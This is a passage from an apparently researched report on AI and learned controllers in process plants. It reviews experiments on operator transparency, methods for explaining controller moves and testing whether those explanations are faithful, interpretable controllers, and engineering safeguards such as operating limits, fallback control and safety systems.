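Seeing what a program is doing also doesn't show an operator how to work with it. Operators complained that they had no clear strategy for when the program was on hold, and they wanted more control over the program. To take over halfway through a start-up, an operator has to know which steps are complete, which can wait and what the program will do when it resumes.

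Other features of the experiment make it hard to choose between these reasons. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, and the operators were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled the whole plant. Accounts of the comparison also differ. Van de Merwe and colleagues attribute the poorer detection to the displays, but Jamieson's slides seem to compare crews with and without the program. If the slides are correct, the automation itself may have caused the poorer detection.

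Automation can have this effect in a simpler setting. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested four levels of automation on a simulated plant that mixed an imaginary chemical. With more automation, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but people were less aware of its state and handled faults worse. The researchers had made the task simple enough for psychology students.

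Researchers dispute whether professional crews lose touch with a plant in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for times when operators had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases but concluded, after experts examined them, that the expected decline in performance was absent. They also found no consistent trade-off in two other experiments on automated procedures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested for the trade-off, or "lumberjack effect".

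Some AI controllers resemble the components in the successful experiments. The Yokkaichi controller moves two valves, and a screen could show its commands beside them. The language-model agents in the simulated acetone plant are more like the start-up program, because they can change several setpoints and start equipment after a fault. Their actions may be even harder to display, because the start-up program followed procedures that its designers could list in advance, whereas an AI agent may change its plan after each new reading. A list of its next five actions could be out of date before the operator finished reading it.

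### The agent transparency model

The best-known proposal for what an agent's display should contain is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues developed for the US military. It divides the information into three levels. If an AI agent were running a distillation column, its display could say:

1. The agent is cutting the reflux from 5.0 to 4.6 tonnes an hour.
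2. It is doing so because the product is purer than necessary and less reflux will save steam.
3. It predicts that the product will stay within its limit for the next hour, but is less certain about this if the feed changes.

Level 1 is transparency in the narrow sense. Level 2 adds an explanation, and level 3 adds a prediction and its uncertainty. Each level includes the information from the levels below it, so researchers can test whether people perform better as the display shows more.

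Skraaning and colleagues reviewed these tests and found the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model. Performance sometimes improved, but not steadily from one level to the next. Some results showed a convincing rise in trust, but others showed a rise in only part of the data. Most effects on workload were weak, although one study found large effects on some aspects of it. One study found several small gains in situation awareness, another found none, and three reported no measurements of it.

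One problem is that researchers disagreed about what information belonged at each level. Even the laboratory that developed SAT put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays. Comparing levels 1 and 2 could therefore test different things in different experiments. The review also recommends including a control group with none of the added information, because comparing levels with one another can't fully show whether people need the display.

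Two of the review's three authors had also analyzed the nuclear experiments, in which an agent's displays did not help, so they may have been more inclined than most to doubt the model. But another review, by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, independently found the same inconsistencies in the displays. Nearly all the research that Skraaning and colleagues found on showing people what automation is doing came from military command and control, and they advise the nuclear industry to use that research with caution.

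### AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

A control room experiment tested something closer to the AI systems that plants might buy. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people run a simulated chemical plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The participants were split into two groups, both with alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI system that displayed the probable cause of a fault, a shortened procedure and, where needed, an exact setting for a controller.

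A model based partly on expert knowledge diagnosed the fault and gave a range for the setting. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then calculated the exact value. The screen showed this value if it fell within the range, and otherwise showed only the range. Participants decided whether to follow the advice and made the changes themselves.

Each person worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power so that the tank did not lose pressure too quickly. The hardest began with a temperature control failure that nobody could repair from the control room. While a field operator worked on it, the participant had to keep the reactor from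 overheating amid a flood of alarms.

People with the AI reacted and recovered faster, and they followed the written procedure more closely. They had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the consequences of the faults were similar. The group without the AI scored higher on overall performance. That result is hard to interpret, because Abbas and colleagues based the score on recovery time, which was shorter with the AI.

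Situation awareness was lower in the group with the AI, although the paper's abstract says the system increased it. One possible reason, based on eye tracking, is that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the full procedures during critical alarms. They also opened fewer of the screens that show each part of the process. This let them follow good advice quickly, but they would have had less information for noticing when the advice was wrong.

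Participants who found the AI easier to understand tended to have better awareness. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant well may also have found the advice easier to follow. The experiment can't separate the effect of showing reasons from that of giving advice, because nobody received the settings without the diagnosis. It also counted departures from the AI's settings as errors, so it did not test whether people could reject a wrong setting.

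### Effects on awareness, workload and accuracy

Transparency has improved accuracy more consistently in other kinds of work than it did for the nuclear start-up program. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered both normal operation and automation failures. The meta-analysis found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed among people working with automation. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

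Better evidence about that comes from tasks in which people judged an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, more transparency led people to accept more of the correct plans and reject more of the incorrect ones. In a similar experiment, people gave more correct responses overall when the agent was more transparent. Many of the explanations in experiments on AI advice did not improve people's judgments in this way. Transparency may have helped here because people could check the plans against known requirements, such as a vehicle's speed and fuel.

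Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, likewise found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting people choose how much information to see did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. A plant that is unsure what to display therefore can't count on getting better results by letting each operator choose.

The results for situation awareness depend partly on how researchers measure it. Only nine of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review measured it, and each found either an improvement or no effect. One experiment found a gain when it tested what people knew about the situation, but none when people rated their own awareness. Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis found an increase overall.

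Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. In the other experiments that reported workload, it stayed the same or fell. Extra information therefore doesn't usually seem to overload people, but the start-up experiment suggests that they can miss a fault even when their workload is unchanged.

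Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They examined awareness, workload and performance separately, so readers can see whether a gain in one comes at the expense of another. But interpreting a display is only part of supervising a ship. A navigator who understands the system's plan may still take over too late, just as a plant operator may understand a controller's move without noticing that a pump has begun to fail.

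Transparency may also affect how often people take over when they don't need to. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* found that remote operators of automated vehicles were more likely to intervene when they had no visual alert about the vehicle's state. The researchers had expected operators without the alert to miss times when they had to intervene, and suggest that the alert reassured people that they could safely do nothing. At Yokkaichi, a display confirming that an unusual valve position was within the tested range might have spared the operators some nervous phone calls, but it might also have discouraged them from calling when something really was wrong.

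### Students, crews and untried controllers

Most of this evidence comes from non-experts, typically university students or local residents, who were the participants in 12 of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review. Of the four experiments that used people with relevant experience, one tested nuclear operators, one tested airline pilots and two tested car drivers. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about the smaller ones.

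*Novices as models of expert operators* reports that simplified nuclear control tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and experts, so students can stand in for operators in tests of whether a display causes too much work. They are less suitable for testing whether a display improves awareness. An experienced operator may already know from the sound of an alarm and two temperatures what a student has to read on the screen, and so gain less from the display. But the operator may also make better use of a detail that means nothing to the student.

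None of these experiments gave licensed crews a learned controller in closed loop and varied what they could see of its actions. The start-up program came closest, but it followed fixed procedures. The experiments also did not follow crews for months, so they do not show whether transparency makes crews leave a controller on for longer, or whether crews stop looking at the extra displays once they are used to them.

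Newer work at Halden studies failures that transparency might expose. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes experiments on a simulated small modular reactor in which automatic systems work against each other, hide a fault in the process or operate outside the conditions they were designed for. The researchers test operators one at a time and plan to look for ways to help them cope. The simulator uses its original screens and built-in automation, so testing how crews react to a learned controller would require a separate experiment.

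## Can a learned controller be explained in a form operators can use?

Suppose an AI controller sets the valve that drains liquid from the bottom of a distillation column. The liquid level is 2 points above its target, so the operator expects the valve to open, but it closes slightly. The feed is 4 degrees hotter than usual, which sends less liquid down the column, so the level may soon fall by itself. Closing the valve could be right, but a display of the valve's position can't show the operator why.

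Suppose also that the controller has learned a very simple rule:

*valve move* = 0.8 × *level deviation* − 0.5 × *feed temperature deviation*

The move is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.4, so the valve closes by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody could read such a rule off a real neural network with thousands of parameters, but researchers have developed several ways to explain its moves, and an operator would learn something different from each.

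### Which readings led to the move

Feature attribution divides a move among the readings that went into it. Most of the work on process control uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The software works out what the controller would do with each combination of readings, replacing any missing reading with a typical value. It then credits each reading with the average change it makes when it joins the others. For two readings, the level's share is:

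½ × (level only − neither) + ½ × (both − temperature only)

When a reading is left out of the calculation, its normal value is used instead. The level alone would open the valve by 1.6 points, the temperature alone would close it by 2.0, and both together close it by 0.4. The level's share is the average of its effect alone and its effect when added to the temperature, or ½ × 1.6 + ½ × (−0.4 + 2.0) = +1.6. The temperature's share, calculated the same way, is −2.0. These shares show the operator that the valve closed because the hot feed outweighed the high level. If the feed thermometer is faulty, the operator has enough reason to reject the move.

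Attribution doesn't show what the column will do next. The hot feed might bring the level back to its target within 20 minutes one night, while on another the level might keep rising because the pump that removes the liquid is failing. The two readings could still be the same on both nights at the moment of the move, and the shares would then be +1.6 and −2.0 each time.

The shares also become ambiguous when readings usually move together. If the level deviation has nearly always been half the temperature deviation, the software could still set a missing reading to normal, or it could estimate that reading from the other one.

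| Readings used | Missing reading set to normal | Missing reading estimated from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Level only | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Temperature only | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Both | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Level's share | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Temperature's share | −2.0 | −0.2 |

Both calculations are correct, and both pairs of shares add up to −0.4, but the second makes it look as if the high level helped close the valve. An operator who suspects a faulty sensor needs the first version, because it shows how the controller uses each reading. But to calculate it, the software has to run the controller on combinations of readings that the plant hardly ever produces, such as hot feed with a normal level, and a neural network may behave strangely on those.

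Each added reading doubles the number of combinations, so 30 readings give more than a billion. Software therefore usually samples the combinations or uses a shortcut.

In *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (2024), chemical engineers Abhinav Garg and Rajagopalan Srinivasan argue for applying such methods to MPC as well as AI. A correct MPC can also look faulty, they write, because it may change conditions in one unit in response to variables in a unit downstream, which the first unit's operator may not be thinking about. One method they discuss, originally designed for fault detection, gives explanations in terms of alarm limits, which operators already know.

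In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) used Shapley values to explain an MPC that adjusts the coolant temperature in a simulated reactor. They trained a neural network to copy the MPC and computed the values for the copy. When they gradually changed the feed concentration, it received the largest Shapley value, the outlet concentration received a smaller one, and the feed temperature, which had not changed, received zero. Once the reactor had settled, the outlet concentration's value returned to zero, while the feed concentration's value remained. An operator could see from this why the coolant did not return to its old temperature. The result is sensible, but an engineer could have predicted it for a reactor with three readings. No operators took part, so despite its title the paper provides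 no evidence about their trust.

Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) point out in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* that a copy may also leave out critical information, and propose applying the attribution method to the MPC itself. Their conference abstract mentions tests on a stirred-tank reactor and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, but gives no results.

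The most practical example for reinforcement learning is a controller for a factory compressed-air system. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained it on a simulator to run several compressors. In simulation, it used about 4 percent less energy than the controller installed at the real site, partly because it avoided unnecessarily high pressure. Shapley values showed that its decisions depended mainly on the system pressure and the forecast demand for air, and much less on the state of individual compressors.

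Bezold and colleagues also calculated sensitivities, meaning how much the output changes when one reading changes slightly. Sensitivities can rank the readings differently from attribution. In the valve example, the controller is more sensitive to a point of level (0.8) than to a degree of temperature (0.5), but attribution gives temperature the larger share of the move because it is further from normal. A screen that labelled both figures "importance" would confuse people.

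Their controller also has a memory of earlier readings, so the same current readings can lead to different moves. An explanation based only on the current readings would leave out the reason for the difference.

### What would have changed the move

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have made the controller act differently. In the valve example, the level pushes the valve open by 1.6 points, and a temperature deviation of 1.6 ÷ 0.5 = 3.2 degrees cancels that. If the feed had been less than 3.2 degrees too hot, the valve would have opened. An operator who knows that the thermometer reads a degree high can see at once that the valve is moving the wrong way.

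This calculation needs only the controller, which engineers can run as often as they like on a separate computer. With many readings, there may be hundreds of possible changes, and some would be useless to an operator. For example, if the column can't run with a hotter feed and a level 5 points higher, it wouldn't help to learn that the valve would have opened under those conditions.

Operators may also want to know what would have happened if the controller had made another move. Answering that takes a model of the process. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers such questions about a reinforcement learning controller. The controller runs two pumps that supply four connected tanks and has to hold the levels in the lower two. Users type a question, and a group of language models chooses a suitable method, runs it and describes the result. With the best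 language model, the system picked the right method for about 97 percent of 90 test questions.

The tanks show how a correct move can look wrong. When the controller adjusted the pumps to reach new targets, the level in one lower tank at first moved away from its target. Kim and colleagues asked what would have happened if the controller had done the opposite. In the simulation, the first tank's level no longer moved the wrong way, but the second tank's did, by a larger amount, and control was worse overall. This kind of answer might have helped with the paper machine, where the MPC overdried the sheet in one place to improve it in another.

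The system can also compare the controller with a completely different one, such as a simple on-off rule. A language model writes the code for the alternative, and sometimes writes one the user did not ask for. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second language model to check the code and a third to help correct it, which reduced the number of failures. They judged the quality of the written explanations themselves and did not test the system with operators.

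The main drawback of this method is that it needs a simulator. Engineers who trained a controller on a simulator already have one, but they have to keep it up to date, because an outdated simulator could give a clear but wrong answer about what the other move would have done. Tan and Hoffmann, who both work at ABB, note in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) that companies overhaul their plants every few years without updating the engineering data. They also say that a detailed physical model of every machine would cost too much, which is one reason companies use black-box models.

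### Where the process is heading

MPC already calculates its most direct explanation, which is the predicted path and the limits that shape it. A limit is active when the plan reaches it. Its shadow price is how much the plan's objective value would change if engineers relaxed the limit by one unit. A limit that isn't active has a shadow price of zero, so shadow prices show which of a hundred limits are affecting the plan.

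Shadow prices don't show which valve or setpoint the MPC is using to hold each limit. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) solves this by splitting each shadow price into contributions from the inputs that are still free to move. In a small two-input example, one limit's shadow price of about −56 is made up of −81 from the first input and +25 from the second. The method pairs that limit with the first input. When several limits compete for the same input, it looks for the best set of pairs overall.

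An operator could use these pairs to find out why an MPC was cutting the steam to a column. Normally the steam would be paired with the purity of the bottom product. If the steam were paired instead with the pressure difference across the column, the column might be flooding, meaning that liquid can't drain properly through the trays. Siang and O'Connor suggest using green for pairs that engineers intended and yellow for unexpected ones.

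They ran the method on 200 days of records from an industrial controller with 30 inputs and 63 outputs. For each input, the three most common situations covered over 99 percent of the observations, so the results fit in a small table. The table also showed that one input was stuck at its lower limit 55 percent of the time. The pairs made sense to engineers on other large controllers too, but there is no agreed set of correct pairs to check them against.

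Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, explain a controller's move by combining active limits with a test of whether the move was necessary. In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30. The explanation from LIME, a standard attribution method, is that it is cold inside and outside. Their method also uses the forecast, and finds that without heating the greenhouse would cool to 17.5°C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18°C. The software tests this kind of reason by removing the move, solving the control problem again and checking whether the predicted path breaks the limit. This explanation is much more useful to an operator because it includes a time, a limit and a prediction to compare with the weather.

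The method needs the MPC's equations and limits, so Naagarajan and colleagues leave black-box learned controllers to future work. It also requires one to three months of operating data and a map of how the variables affect one another, which takes experts one to two weeks to draw by hand.

A reinforcement learning controller has no predicted path to display, but engineers can create one by running a copy of the controller in a simulator. Kim and colleagues do this for the tanks. They also split the predicted reward by tank and by time, which showed that the controller mainly corrected one level at first and both later. Their controller discounts future rewards by 10 percent every 20 seconds, so an error 400 seconds ahead counts 12 percent as much as one now. For a column that takes hours to respond, engineers would do better to show the predicted levels and temperatures than the predicted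 reward.

In the valve example, the screen could show a prediction that the level will fall from 2 points high to 0.5 in the next 20 minutes. This addresses the operator's main worry, though it doesn't explain how the neural network chose its move. It would also expose the failing pump, because the level would rise instead of falling as predicted. Operators can check a prediction like this against the plant within the hour, which they can't do with a list of important readings.

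The display could still share the controller's errors. If engineers trained the controller on a simulator that underestimates how fast the column floods, the predicted path will look safe whenever the controller makes that mistake.

### Copying the controller with a tree or a formula

Engineers can also train a simpler model to imitate the controller and show operators that model instead. A common choice is a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the level is above a certain threshold, with a valve move at the end of each branch. An operator can follow one branch and look at neighbouring branches to see what would have led to a different move.

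Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023), in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, describe the main difficulty, which is that a shallow decision tree is simple but approximate, while a deep one is accurate but can overwhelm its reader. They propose giving machine operators short explanations and experts longer ones. Their paper concerns models that predict product quality, but the problem is probably worse for control because valve positions vary continuously.

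The valve rule shows how quickly a tree can grow. Suppose the level stays within 2 points of normal and the temperature within 4 degrees. A tree that only splits each reading into high or low has four possible outputs. When both readings are high, it outputs the average move for that region, −0.2 points. But if the level is 2 points high and the temperature is barely above normal, the real controller opens the valve by about 1.6 points. The tree is off by about 1.8 points and moves the valve in the wrong direction.

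Dividing each reading into *n* equal bands reduces the largest error to 3.6 ÷ *n*. To keep the error within 0.1 points, the tree needs 36 bands for each reading, or 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible answers, to imitate a formula that fits on one line. Trees suit controllers that switch equipment such as compressors on and off much better than those that make small adjustments.

Software can search for a formula instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several projects that express a controller as a short equation. A formula would be ideal for the valve, but the search gets harder as the number of readings grows, and only an engineer may be able to interpret the resulting equation.

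Bezold and colleagues warn that decision trees and rule tables may imitate a controller well only where training data were plentiful, and become less reliable when conditions change. Operators are most likely to look for an explanation when conditions are unusual, which is when the imitation is weakest.

### What operators in mining and paper making asked for

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from ABB and several partners, tested explanations with eight control room operators from a copper mine and six from a paper pulp plant. The AI only made forecasts. At the mine, it predicted how much copper the flotation process would recover. At the pulp plant, it predicted the Kappa number, which measures how much of the lignin that binds wood fibres remains in the pulp. A dashboard showed the forecast, its past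 accuracy and the sensors that mattered most to the model.

Most operators did not understand the table of important sensors at first. Some took "important" to mean that a sensor measured a cause of the predicted change. They were puzzled when the model treated past Kappa values as important for predicting Kappa, although recent values are often a good guide to the next one. At the mine, the list included variables like the day of the month, which operators never use to run the process. Most people at both sites also thought the model would adjust the important variables automatically. They were used to automation that controls the process, and the dashboard did not make clear that this system only made predictions.

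Operators had similar trouble with the accuracy display. Some mistook the range of likely values for the range in which they should keep the process. Even after an explanation, they generally did not use the display to judge the forecast. Operators may therefore need more training to use confidence figures than participants needed in the experiments with logic puzzles.

Importance scores were still useful for deciding which sensors to look at first. This matters in a control room, since *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* describes people watching dozens or even hundreds of signals. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that the scores alone were not enough. Operators wanted to plot several variables on one chart, as they do on their ordinary screens, and work out how one had affected another. They also wanted an easy way to correct the model and see the effect of their correction.

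In a further test from the same sessions, reported in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered the forecast with paper and asked operators to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven operators at the pulp plant and two of six at the mine relied on the explanations. (These totals don't match the number of participants at either site.) The others looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted the process themselves. All eight mine operators had trouble finding what they needed, because the dashboard left out sensors they rely on.

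A later project, described in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), began with a study of how ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants solve problems. When a variable drifts, the operators plot related variables over about the past eight hours. If the cause isn't obvious, they look for a similar situation from weeks, months or even a year earlier and see what worked then.

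The researchers built this habit into their next dashboard. When the model predicted that Kappa would leave its target range of 27 to 32, the screen showed importance scores and five similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed in range. Five operators tried it. Four said the combination of cases and scores helped them understand the forecast best, and three chose the past cases alone as the best guide to what to adjust. They also asked for more context, such as the date of each case, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and anything unusual happening at the time.

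Five people is a very small sample, and some of the sensor names on the dashboard were wrong, so the participants had to treat it as a mock-up. But the request for past cases fits what operators already do, and showing such cases would also work well for a learned controller. In the valve example, the screen could show what the controller did the last five times the level and feed temperature were both high, and how the level changed over the next hour. Operators would see some of the controller's record in the conditions they were facing, without needing to understand Shapley values.

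Feedback would be harder to provide. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, based on a design process that involved pulp mill operators throughout, recommends giving people insights they can use immediately and letting them give feedback quickly. But ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook* notes that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. A retrained controller must also be tested again before it goes back into service, so an operator who reported a bad move could still be working with the old version weeks later.

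### Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the controller produced its output. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation clear or whether the control move was right. A faithful explanation of a bad move can be very useful because it shows what went wrong.

The valve example shows how an unfaithful explanation can look excellent. Suppose again that, in the plant's records, the level deviation has always been half the temperature deviation. Engineers train a copy of the controller on these records and get this rule:

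*valve move* = −0.2 × *level deviation*

The copy reproduces every recorded move exactly. When the level is 2 points high, for example, it correctly predicts that the controller will close the valve by 0.4 points. Engineers who tested it on more records from the same period would find no errors. Suppose the level sensor then fails and reads 2 points high while the feed temperature is normal. The copy still predicts that the valve will close by 0.4 points, but the real controller opens it by 1.6. Readings that normally move together, as these two do, often separate when a sensor fails, which is when an operator most needs a correct explanation.

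Engineers can check whether an explanation matches the real controller by changing one reading at a time and comparing the controller's response with the one the explanation predicts. Bezold and colleagues ran similar checks directly on their compressor controller, using hand-made and often extreme inputs that were not in its training data. They varied the pressure and the forecast demand and looked at when the controller switched compressors on. Because they tested the controller rather than a copy, errors in a copy could not affect the results, but the tests covered only the situations the researchers thought of.

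Another test uses a controller whose reasons are already known. If an attribution method can't recover 0.8 and −0.5 from the valve rule, nobody should trust it on a neural network. MPC suits this test because engineers can look up which limits are active. Naagarajan and colleagues had people write down the correct reasons for a set of moves, then scored each method's explanations from 0 to 1 on how well they matched those reasons. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.48, against 0.31 for LIME and 0.30 for Shapley values. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the scores were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.31.

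These results support the idea that an explanation of MPC should include its limits and predictions. But a score of 0.41 is low, and a simplified version that used only physical relationships did almost as well on the chemical process, at 0.40. Naagarajan and colleagues report a score of about 0.88 after tuning the method's thresholds to an application, but they describe this tuning as post hoc, so the method might do worse on new cases. Experts gave the explanations an average of 3.3 out of 5 for accuracy, but barely agreed with one another.

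The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score which, despite its name, measures how closely an explanation repeats the observations supplied to it. A simple method that mostly restated them scored almost 1, while the paper's own method scored 0.09 on the chemical process. The score is misleading in cases like the greenhouse heating, where the cause was a forecast. The forecast isn't among the current readings, so a correct explanation gets a low score. A company that buys an explanation tool should ask how the seller measured faithfulness.

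People can also take part in these tests by predicting what a model will do. Brorsson and colleagues found a flaw in this method when their operators predicted the process instead of the model's forecast. If the forecast was accurate, an operator could get the right answer without understanding the model. They recommend including cases where the hidden forecast is wrong. A test of a learned controller would include some bad moves, and operators would have to predict what the controller was about to do, not what it should do.

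Language models can introduce further errors into an explanation. Naagarajan and colleagues limit this risk by having other software find the cause and using the language model only to put the evidence into sentences, which engineers can then check against that evidence. Engineers couldn't make this check if the language model had to work out the reason itself from the readings and the controller's move.

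### Do interpretable controllers perform worse?

Interpretable controllers don't need a separate explanation, which might not match what the controller actually does. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* starts with the recipes that many plants already use, which set out the steps of an operation and leave the details to simple linear controllers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the numbers in the recipe and the settings of those controllers. The paper reports that this needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles limits on quality and safety better. However, engineers have to choose the recipe's structure first, and the algorithm can't find a strategy outside that structure.

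A partly readable design may control better than an opaque one. In 2024, Bloor and colleagues built a PID controller into a neural network, so that the network adjusted the gains and the PID formula calculated the controller's output. On a simulated reactor, this controller followed its targets better than either an ordinary reinforcement learning controller or a PID controller with fixed gains, especially for targets not included in its training. An operator could check the output with a calculator but could not see why the network had changed the gains.

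Fully readable formulas have also done well in simulations. In 2021, Landajuela and colleagues published a method of searching for short equations that could act as controllers. Across eight standard test problems, such as balancing a pole, the equations scored better on average than seven leading reinforcement learning methods that used neural networks. In 2018, Hein, Udluft and Runkler compared two ways to obtain a formula on three test problems, one of which imitates the difficulties of industrial equipment. Formulas optimised for control performed better than formulas fitted to copy an existing opaque controller. Engineers who want a readable controller should therefore probably train one directly, since a poor copy may make readable rules look worse than they are.

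These results support Rudin's argument that people shouldn't assume interpretable models perform worse. But the test problems have far fewer readings than a refinery unit, and comparisons of interpretable and opaque learned controllers on working plants are hard to find. So nobody can yet give a general figure for how much performance a plant would lose by using an interpretable controller.

Even a real loss might be worth accepting. Suppose that an opaque controller saves 4 percent of a plant's energy while it is on, as the compressor controller did in simulation, and a readable one saves 3 percent. If operators leave the opaque controller on for 70 percent of the time and the readable one for 95 percent, the average savings are:

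Opaque: 4 × 0.70 = 2.80 percent

Readable: 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 percent

The readable controller comes out slightly ahead, but only because the example assumes operators leave it on longer. If operators left both on 95 percent of the time, the opaque one would save 3.8 percent. A company would have to measure how long operators leave each controller on before choosing between them on these grounds.

As with the paper machine, operators who can read the rule may still be puzzled by a move. The valve rule doesn't predict whether the level is about to fall, so the company might get more from adding a forecast of the level to the screen than from replacing the neural network with a formula.

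## Can operating limits and manual takeover replace understanding?

If nobody can explain an AI controller's moves in a form operators can use, the company can still limit what the controller can do and keep an operator ready to take over. The engineers who set the limits need to understand the process well enough to know which conditions are dangerous, but they don't need to understand the controller. The operator needs enough time and skill to act.

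### What each safeguard catches

Suppose an AI controller sets the valve that drains a vessel. Engineers could program the distributed control system (DCS) to keep the valve between 30 and 70 percent open. If a software fault makes the controller output 100 percent, the valve opens only to 70 percent.

This limit applies to the valve, not the liquid level. A valve 40 percent open is within its range, but the vessel may still overflow if the inflow is high. Engineers can penalise high levels in training, but Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a controller will keep within such limits, either in training or in service. Some methods guarantee this only on average, while process plants usually need it at every step. In the simulated acetone plant, high column pressure stops the process at 1.35 bar. A controller that held the pressure at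 1.05 bar for nine hours and 1.40 bar for the tenth would trip the plant, even though its average of 1.085 bar would satisfy an average limit of 1.1 bar.

Alarms bring in a person, who can deal with problems that no engineer programmed a response to, while fallback to ordinary control works without human intervention. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a design in which a supervisory layer checks each move a learned controller proposes. The layer accepts the move if it meets set conditions for stability and safety. Otherwise, an MPC or a simpler stabilising controller takes over. This check can stop a harmful move before it reaches the valve, without anyone having to interpret the neural network. However, the check can be only as good as the measurements and process knowledge it relies on.

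Engineers can also decide before start-up whether to use the AI. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests trained controllers in simulation with noisy sensors, delays and drift. The method approves a controller, rejects it or abstains, and the plant uses PID or MPC if it abstains. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of the test scenarios. On a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4 percent of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. It approved or rejected 88.6 percent of the controllers.

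The method also guarantees that it will wrongly approve at most 10 percent of the controllers it examines. The share of unsafe controllers among those it approves can be much higher. If it examined 100 controllers and approved only 20, the guarantee would allow 10 of those 20 to be unsafe. The guarantee also holds only if the plant's conditions resemble the mix of normal and difficult scenarios that engineers specified beforehand.

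The safety instrumented system protects the plant when everything else has failed, but a trip is an expensive way to correct a controller. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, puts an oil refinery's lost production at easily more than $1 million an hour.

### Trouble inside the limits

A controller can run a plant badly for years without crossing a limit. If a column needs 10 tonnes of steam an hour and the AI uses 3 percent too much, the company wastes 2,400 tonnes over 8,000 hours of operation. No alarm sounds, and an operator has no obvious moment to take over. To find the waste, engineers would have to compare the steam use with that of a similar period or another controller.

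A slow loss of safety margin is more dangerous. Suppose a reactor's cooling system can remove at most 100 units of heat, and each extra degree makes the reaction produce 3 percent more. If the reaction normally produces 70 units, the temperature can rise by 12 degrees before the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove. An AI controller that has learned to save money by running the reactor harder might raise the normal heat to 95 units. The normal temperature is the same as before, but after a rise of less than 2 degrees, the temperature will now keep climbing even with the cooling fully on. An alarm set at 5 degrees above normal would sound too late for the operator to recover by adding cooling.

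Engineers could prevent this by also limiting how much of the cooling capacity the controller may use. They would have to know that the reserve matters, which requires understanding the reactor but not the neural network.

A faulty sensor can defeat several safeguards at once. Safety engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the chances that each protection fails. In exida's example, a plant loses its cooling water once every two years. A fire follows only if the process design, the operator and a relief valve all fail to prevent it and the released material ignites:

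0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021 fires a year

That is about one fire in 48,000 years, but the multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose a level sensor sticks once in 10 years and causes the AI controller to overfill a tank. If the alarm has its own sensor and fails one time in 20, the tank overfills without warning once in 200 years. If the alarm uses the stuck sensor, this happens once in 10 years. Switching to a PID loop that reads the same sensor wouldn't prevent the overfill.

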